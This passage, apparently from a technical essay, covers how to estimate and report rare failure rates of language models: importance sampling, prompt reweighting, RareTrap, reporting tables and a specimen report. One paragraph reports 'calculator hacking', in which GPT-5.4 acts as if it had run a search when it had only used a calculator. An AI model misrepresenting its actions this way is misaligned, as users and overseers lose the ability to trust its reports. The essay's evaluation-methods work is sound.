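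The held-out risks seem to have been weighted estimates too. The paper does not state this explicitly, but it describes no other way of measuring them, and drawing 10,000 naive samples for each of the roughly 5,400 held-out queries would have required about 54 million responses per model. If so, the test checks the forecasting formula but provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of the estimates that go into it.

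The 1,000-prompt example shows how such a test can succeed when the forecast is wrong. Suppose every one of the 7,725 rewordings fails at 10⁻⁵ and the estimator again returns 10⁻³ in 1% of cases. About 1% of each set, or 23 evaluation queries and 54 held-out queries, would then have an estimate of 10⁻³. The forecast chance that 100 new queries include one riskier than 10⁻⁴ would be 63%, which would match the held-out estimates, but the true chance is zero.

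Checking the estimates against naive samples would avoid this. One response to each held-out query would test the average risk, since the expected number of failures is the sum of the true probabilities. For a threshold of 10%, 100 responses to each query with a high estimate would show whether its true risk is above the threshold. Taking 100 responses to each of a random selection of the other queries would show whether the estimates had missed many risky ones.

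### Weighting prompts to match real traffic

Even perfect estimates for every test prompt describe only the test set. To forecast the failure rate in deployment, the evaluator can apply importance sampling to the prompts as well, weighting each one by its share of real traffic divided by its share of the test set.

Suppose half the test prompts are harmful requests, on which the model fails 1% of the time, and half are ordinary ones, on which it fails once in a million. The unweighted failure rate is 0.5%. If harmful requests make up 0.1% of real traffic, the weighted rate is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. But if that 0.1% is the evaluator's guess and the real share is 1%, the true rate is about 10⁻⁴, nine times higher. More test prompts or more samples per prompt would not reduce this error.

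An evaluator who has examples of real traffic can use a classifier to estimate the weights. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on using language models in place of consumer panels, trains a classifier to tell synthetic customer profiles from real ones and converts its output into weights. It then computes the effective sample size (ESS) and treats an ESS above 10% of the number of profiles as adequate, and one between 1% and 10% as usable with caution.

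That standard is too lenient for rare failures. Suppose coding tasks make up 30% of traffic but only ten of 1,000 test prompts. Each coding prompt then gets a weight of 30, and each of the others gets about 0.7. The effective sample size is 105, just above the 10% threshold, but ten prompts represent nearly a third of all use. If one of them fails 10% of the time, it alone adds 0.3 percentage points to the forecast. If the riskiest tasks make up 1% of coding traffic, the ten prompts will probably include none of them.

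Estimated weights can also be wrong in ways that the ESS doesn't show. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reweight one set of coding problems to predict a model's average score on another. They fit a neural network to the prompts in each set, use the two networks to estimate each prompt's probability under each set, and clip the largest weights. Their proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the true probabilities are known, but in practice they can only be estimated.

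The predictions were off by an average of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was about 0.3 when Gaussian mixtures, a standard statistical model, replaced the neural networks. A maximum-entropy model had an error of 0.017. Its errors in one direction were almost exactly the reverse of its errors in the other, as would happen if it ignored the weights and reported the average score of the set it started from. If that is the explanation, reweighting reduced the error only from 0.017 to 0.011. Both errors are too large for estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

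A developer with access to real traffic can avoid prompt weights. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random conversations from an existing OpenAI model, had the next model write a new final response to each, and compared the failure rates in those responses with the rates after release. When they used recent ChatGPT conversations, the forecasts were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the factor was 2.44. Older and less representative prompts therefore made the forecasts less accurate, but not by orders of magnitude, at least for failures common enough to be counted.

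The largest error for GPT-5.4 came mostly from a different source, the mismatch between the test software and the live product. The error was in the forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues separated the effect of the software mismatch from that of the older prompts. Without the mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

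Like any naive sampling, sampling real traffic can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest over-sampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. The correction would again require prompt weights, but the developer would know them exactly because it chose the sampling rates.

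### Failure rates for randomly generated prompts

Another approach is to measure the failure rate under an artificial, exactly specified prompt distribution. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do this with a method called RareTrap. A program draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and uses a fixed formula to convert them into 40 points in the space that a second model, the surrogate, uses to represent tokens. It replaces each point with the nearest token and sends the resulting text to the target model. The method doesn't require the target's internals or token probabilities, so it works on models available only through a paid interface.

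RareTrap then uses subset simulation, an early form of multilevel splitting. In each round, it keeps the 100 of 1,000 prompts that produce the most severe responses, then refills the set by making small changes to their random numbers. The rounds stop once at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target severity, and each completed round multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Qwen3-14B, two rounds raised the response-length cut-off to 330 and then 562 tokens. In the final set, 39.4% of prompts produced responses longer than 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or 0.39%.

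The failures in these tests were responses that waste computing power, either by running to at least 20,000 tokens or by repeating themselves almost endlessly. The table gives the estimated rate of overlong responses for six of the ten open-weight models, first with the target model as its own surrogate and then with the small model Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate.

| Target model | Target as surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
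|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Changing the surrogate changed Nemotron's rate by a factor of 59. Nemotron looks much worse than Mistral with one surrogate and about ten times better with the other. Eshra and colleagues recommend comparing models under a shared surrogate, so that all of them receive the same distribution of prompts, but the choice of shared surrogate also affects the comparison. With Qwen3-0.6B, two newer models have similar rates of repetitive responses, 5.7% and 5.0%, but with Qwen2.5-0.5B, one model's rate is seven times the other's. Rates also vary with prompt length. Qwen3-14B's rate of overlong responses, estimated with Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate, fell from 1.0% to 0.09% as the prompts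 grew from 20 to 80 tokens.

With the same surrogate, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting exceeded 20,000 tokens on 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high setting did so on 0.03%. Some of that difference may come from the provider's safety filter, which blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to Claude. A rate measured this way describes the whole service, including any such filter.

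Eshra and colleagues compared the average of five RareTrap runs with naive sampling in four configurations, and every average fell within the naive 95% interval. They limit their claims about accuracy to the range these checks cover. Naive sampling would have been good enough for many of the published rates. For example, RareTrap used 2,800 responses to estimate Qwen3-14B's failure rate of 0.39%. The same number of naive samples would contain about 11 failures, giving a relative error of 30%. RareTrap's advantage is clearer at the lowest rates, around 10⁻⁴, where 3,700 naive samples would usually contain no failures or one.

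Eshra and colleagues say the results are not estimates of how often these failures occur in use. The prompts are strings of unrelated characters from several scripts, which hardly any user would send. Reweighting could not turn the results into a deployment forecast, because nearly every prompt in the sample would get a weight close to zero, and the sample would contain almost none of the ordinary questions that make up real traffic.

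## How should a reweighted failure rate be reported?

A published failure rate should come with enough detail for readers to tell what it measures and how wrong it could be. Failure rates change with the prompts, the judge and the sampling settings. A reweighted estimate also depends on the proposal distribution, whose samples may have missed most of the failures. The table lists what an evaluator should publish and the problem each item helps detect.

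| What to publish | Problem it helps to catch |
|---|---|
| Event, judge and cut-off, and which flagged responses people read | One false alarm with a large weight supplies most of the estimate |
| Exact prompts, how the evaluator chose them, and their weights in any average | Readers take the rate for one wording as the rate for a whole topic |
| Target model's version, system prompt, temperature, truncation, length limit and software | The estimate describes a set-up that nobody uses |
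| Estimator: plain, self-normalised or clipped, with any threshold | Clipping or self-normalising biases the estimate |
| How the evaluator built the proposal, on which data, and how many others they tried | The evaluator kept the run with the smallest error bar, which had missed some failures |
| Samples and hits in each run, including runs with zero estimates | Dropping the zeros makes the average too high |
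| ESS over hits, the largest hit's share of the total weight, and k̂ | A few responses determine the result |
| Reference run: samples, hits, 95% interval, and the hits' weights under the proposal | The proposal rarely produces some kinds of failure |
| Prompts left out of any comparison, and the rule for leaving them out | The comparison favours one method |
| Range of rates in which a reference tested the method | Success on common failures lends credit to untested estimates of rare ones |
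| Cost of building the proposal, sampling and judging | A saving in samples hides a higher total cost |

### Details that are easy to leave out

The definition of the event often includes conditions beyond the named behaviour. In their sycophancy test, Angell and colleagues had a judge model score each response from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and again for coherence, and counted a hit only if both scores were at least 50. Without the coherence condition, garbled text from a strongly steered model could count as a hit, which would make the proposal's hit rate look better even though such hits have almost no weight.

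Readers also need the estimator's formula. MATS, a research training programme, summarises a study of two methods for estimating how often AI agents solve difficult tasks. Both methods had lower variance than naive sampling but were biased. One, expert best-of-N, severely underestimated the solve rate on every task, which the study attributes to a flawed reweighting factor. Readers could not have found that flaw from the solve rates and error bars alone.

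An evaluator should separate the prompts used for tuning from those used for testing. Angell and colleagues report on all 313 StrongREJECT requests together, including the 31 or so they used for tuning. The proposal may fit those requests better than the rest, and reporting accuracy separately on the other 282 or so would show whether it does.

It also helps to mark which estimates are high enough to check by naive sampling. Angell and colleagues' table of rewordings gives six estimates for original requests, ranging from zero to 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. Only the highest is large enough that 10,000 naive samples would usually contain a hit. The table presents all six in the same way, so the other five look just as well supported.

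Publishing the samples lets others recompute the other reported figures. Xun and colleagues released all one billion of their responses with token IDs and labels, so other researchers can define a new behaviour and relabel the same responses. If the text is too dangerous to release, an evaluator can still publish each sample's verdict and its log-probability under both models, which is enough to recalculate the estimate, the error bar and every weight diagnostic.

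### Stating the uncertainty

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works when estimates scatter symmetrically around the true rate and the sample shows how widely they scatter. Neither condition holds in the two-path example, where the proposal almost never produces the most common failure, answer B. With 1,000 samples, 99% of runs give an interval of about 0.94 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.06 × 10⁻⁶, far below the true rate of 10⁻⁵. The 95% interval contains the true rate only about 1% of the time, because only runs that contain answer B have wide enough intervals.

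Calculating the confidence interval on a log scale keeps its lower end above zero. If the relative standard error is 50%, the symmetric 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 1.98 times the estimate, and a slightly larger error makes its lower end negative. The log-scale interval runs from 0.38 to 2.7 times the estimate, which is more realistic for a positive, skewed quantity. At a relative standard error of 10%, the two intervals are nearly the same. Neither interval accounts for a kind of failure that the run missed.

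Quantiles over repeated runs show how much the estimates vary without assuming a particular distribution, but they need many runs. The largest of ten errors has only a 40% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile, and raising that chance to 95% takes 59 runs. Yang and colleagues drew 64,000 samples from each trained proposal, enough for 500 separate estimates of 128 samples each. But all 500 share one proposal, so they don't show how much the estimate would change if someone trained the proposal again. Quantile log error also requires the true rate, so an evaluator can report it only for events with a good reference value for that rate. For other events, the evaluator can list the individual estimates.

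The headline figure from repeated runs should be the mean of their estimates, including any zeros. If five runs of equal size give 2, 2, 3, 3 and 40 × 10⁻⁷, the mean is 10⁻⁶ and the median is 3 × 10⁻⁷. The median describes a typical run, but for a skewed unbiased estimator it is usually too low. Reporting both shows how much the result depends on one run.

The wording should match what the evidence can establish. These examples assume a plain estimate with correct weights, and "failure" means a response that the judge flags.

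| Evidence | Wording the evidence supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁷; no hits in 10,000 naive samples | "The rate is probably at least 10⁻⁸ and below 3 × 10⁻⁴." | "The rate is 2 × 10⁻⁷." |
| No hits in 1,000 weighted samples; no reference run | "The weighted run found no failures, which sets no useful upper limit." | "The rate is below 0.003." |
| No hits in a million naive samples | "The rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence." | "The model does not fail on this prompt." |
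| Weighted estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ ± 3%; 25 hits in a million naive samples | "The rate is about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and naive sampling puts it between 1.6 and 3.7 × 10⁻⁵." | "The rate is 2 × 10⁻⁵, to within 6%." |

Markov's inequality gives the lower limit in the first row, which is a twentieth of the estimate. In the second row, 1,000 samples without a hit limit only the proposal's failure rate to 0.003. The target model's rate could be higher if the proposal rarely samples the target's failures.

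### Claiming a saving

A saving is meaningful only if both methods reach the same accuracy. Let N be the number of naive samples needed for that accuracy, and n the number of weighted samples. Then

saving = N(g + j) / [B + n(g′ + s + j)]

Here g is the cost of generating one response from the target model, g′ is the cost of generating one from the proposal, s is the cost of computing a response's probability under both models, and j is the cost of judging a response. B is the cost of building the proposal, including generating and judging trial responses. Dividing N by n gives only the saving in samples, which can be very different from the saving in total cost.

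Yang and colleagues publish both figures. The table shows four events in which GPT-2 Small has to produce three words in order within ten tokens.

| Words | True rate | Saving in samples | Saving in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the", "was", "and" | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 12-fold | None; 59 times dearer |
| "the", "was", "people" | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 113-fold | None; 2.4 times dearer |
| "a", "the", "king" | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 388-fold | 1.4-fold |
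| "the", "was", "village" | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,020-fold | 7.6-fold |

The ratios imply that building each proposal took as much compute as drawing about 68,000 naive responses. Naive sampling needs about 3/p samples to estimate a failure rate p to within a factor of ten in 95% of runs, the accuracy used here. Retraining therefore saves compute on these events only when the failure rate is below about 4 × 10⁻⁵.

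These figures include almost nothing for judging, because a program can check for a word with negligible compute. For single-token events, the program checked each of the 38,400 responses used in training. If a judge model had to do this, training alone would take 38,400 verdicts. An evaluator who used that many verdicts on naive samples instead could reach the same accuracy for any rate above about 8 × 10⁻⁵.

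Judging responses can easily take more compute than generating them. For sycophancy and hallucination, Angell and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to score each response twice, while the models that generated the responses had only seven or eight billion parameters. When judging takes most of the compute, the extra compute needed to run a steered model hardly matters, and the saving depends mainly on how many responses must be judged.

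The compute needed per prompt to build a proposal also depends on how many prompts share it. Suppose tuning takes 5,000 trial responses, after which 1,000 weighted samples are as accurate as 10,000 naive ones, and every response takes the same compute. For a single prompt, reweighting reduces total compute by a factor of 10,000/6,000, or 1.7. If 313 prompts share the proposal, tuning adds only about 16 responses per prompt, and the factor rises to 9.8. Angell and colleagues use one proposal for all requests, so tuning may add little compute per request, but they leave tuning out of their claim of 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

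Xun and colleagues measure compute in a simpler unit, the model inference. They count computing a gradient the same as generating or scoring a response, which they say is accurate to within a factor of two. They don't count calls to the separate model that writes candidate system prompts, and acknowledge that this understates the compute used by methods that rely on it. Inferences are easier to compare across laboratories than seconds on a particular processor, but the evaluator has to add the judge's compute separately.

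The headline should also name the task for which the saving holds. The 30× in the title of *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, the post that introduced Logit Path Extrapolation, is for ranking prompts by risk, not for measuring their failure rates.

### A specimen report

The following report is for an invented model and a single harmful request, R.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
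| Event and judge | A StrongREJECT judge score of 0.75 or more. Staff read the 50 heaviest weighted hits and all the naive hits for R, and found no false alarms. |
| Target model | Production version and system prompt, temperature 1.0, no truncation, at most 256 tokens |
| Estimator | Plain importance sampling, without clipping |
| Proposal | One steered model, tuned on 30,000 trial responses to 30 other requests. We tried no other proposals. |
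| Weighted samples | Five runs of 2,000 with different seeds; 1,900 hits in total; no zero estimates |
| Weighted estimates | 1.9, 2.1, 2.2, 2.6 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶; mean 2.4 × 10⁻⁶, with a standard error of 10% |
| Weights of the hits | ESS 107; largest share 4%; k̂ 0.58, against a limit of 0.69 |
| Reference run | 1,000,000 naive samples with nine hits; 95% interval 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Naive hits scored under the proposal | Three resemble the weighted hits. The other six are a second kind of answer, with weights near 1, which no weighted run produced. |
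| Tests on other requests | 40 requests with 100,000 naive samples each. We kept the 26 with at least 20 hits in the first half. On 24 of them, the weighted estimate was within a factor of two of the second half's rate. |
| Range | Tested at rates above about 4 × 10⁻⁴. The rate for R is far lower. |
| Cost | 40,000 responses from steered models and 1,000,000 naive ones for R, plus 4,000,000 naive ones for the tests, all judged. We claim no saving. |
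| Conclusion | The failure rate for R is about 9 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal missed a kind of answer that makes up roughly two thirds of the failures. |

A misleading summary of the same work could read:

> Request R has a failure rate of (2.4 ± 0.2) × 10⁻⁶. Our unbiased estimator had an effective sample size of 7,400 out of 10,000. It agreed with naive sampling on 24 of 26 test requests, and it used 100 times fewer samples.

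The summary's supporting figures are accurate, but its weighted failure rate is about a quarter of the naive estimate. It leaves out the nine naive hits, which show that the weighted rate is too low. The effective sample size it gives is for all samples, most of which are refusals, while the effective sample size for hits alone is 107. The 26 test requests fail at least 40 times as often as R, and 14 others are missing because they had too few hits. Counting the trial responses would reduce the 100-fold saving to 25-fold, and the weighted run didn't reach the same accuracy anyway.

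Every diagnostic based on the weights looks good in this example, so an evaluator without a large reference run would have no warning. Suppose the evaluator could draw only 10,000 naive samples for R and found no hits, which would happen about 91% of the time. Half the lowest of the five weighted estimates is 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a lower limit with about 97% confidence. The naive samples give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The evaluator should report that range, which is wide but contains the true rate, and describe 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ as an estimate for the kinds of failure that the proposal found.

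### What current guidance covers

Government guidance on AI evaluation supports several items on the list, but it mostly addresses benchmark scores. NIST, the US standards agency, summarises its February 2026 report AI 800-3 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. The summary recommends that evaluators define the quantity they are measuring and disclose their assumptions, but it does not mention weighted samples or rare failures.

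NIST's main distinction still applies to failure rates. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two need different intervals. Suppose one of 100 prompts fails 1% of the time and the others never fail. The average failure rate on those prompts is 10⁻⁴, and an evaluator might measure it to within 5%. But as an estimate of the failure rate in the population the prompts came from, 10⁻⁴ has a relative standard error of about 100%, because it depends on a single prompt.

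A second NIST document, the draft AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks and includes a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST invited comments on the draft until March 31, 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, doesn't mention weighted estimates either.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and regional bodies that includes the US, the UK and the EU, issued further guidance titled *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network asks evaluators to define precisely in writing what they measure and to record each change to the procedure, the reason for it and its effect on the results. For a reweighted estimate, that record would show how many proposals the evaluator tried. But the guidance excludes the interpretation of results. It also excludes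 propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and therefore include measurements of failure rates.

The network also recommends checking automated judges against human judgements on a representative sample. This is sensible for benchmarks, but a sample of a few hundred responses is too small to detect the rare false alarms that can make up most of a low estimated failure rate. The evaluator therefore also needs to read the flagged responses with the largest weights. In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* introduced a statistical framework for assessing how reliable judge models are, which could supplement that reading.

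The institute's other statistical work focuses on data with several levels, such as repeated answers to questions grouped by subject. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for fitting hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the variation at each level together. Such models are still largely absent from AI evaluation, according to *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*. An evaluator can't simply enter weighted hits into a model designed for ordinary counts. Entering the specimen's 1,900 hits from 10,000 samples without their weights would give 19%, which is the failure rate under the proposal.

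The AI Security Institute's *Probabilistic Methods* agenda lists the estimation of rare failures among the research topics for its Alignment Project, which also gave Angell and colleagues a grant. In a separate post about unsanctioned behaviour, the institute describes a common criticism of safety research, that when researchers deliberately search for a behaviour, its frequency in real use remains unclear.

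OpenAI's published forecasts address that criticism with unweighted counts. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with the rates after release and published both the typical error and the largest. A developer that published reweighted forecasts could do the same for failures common enough to count after release.
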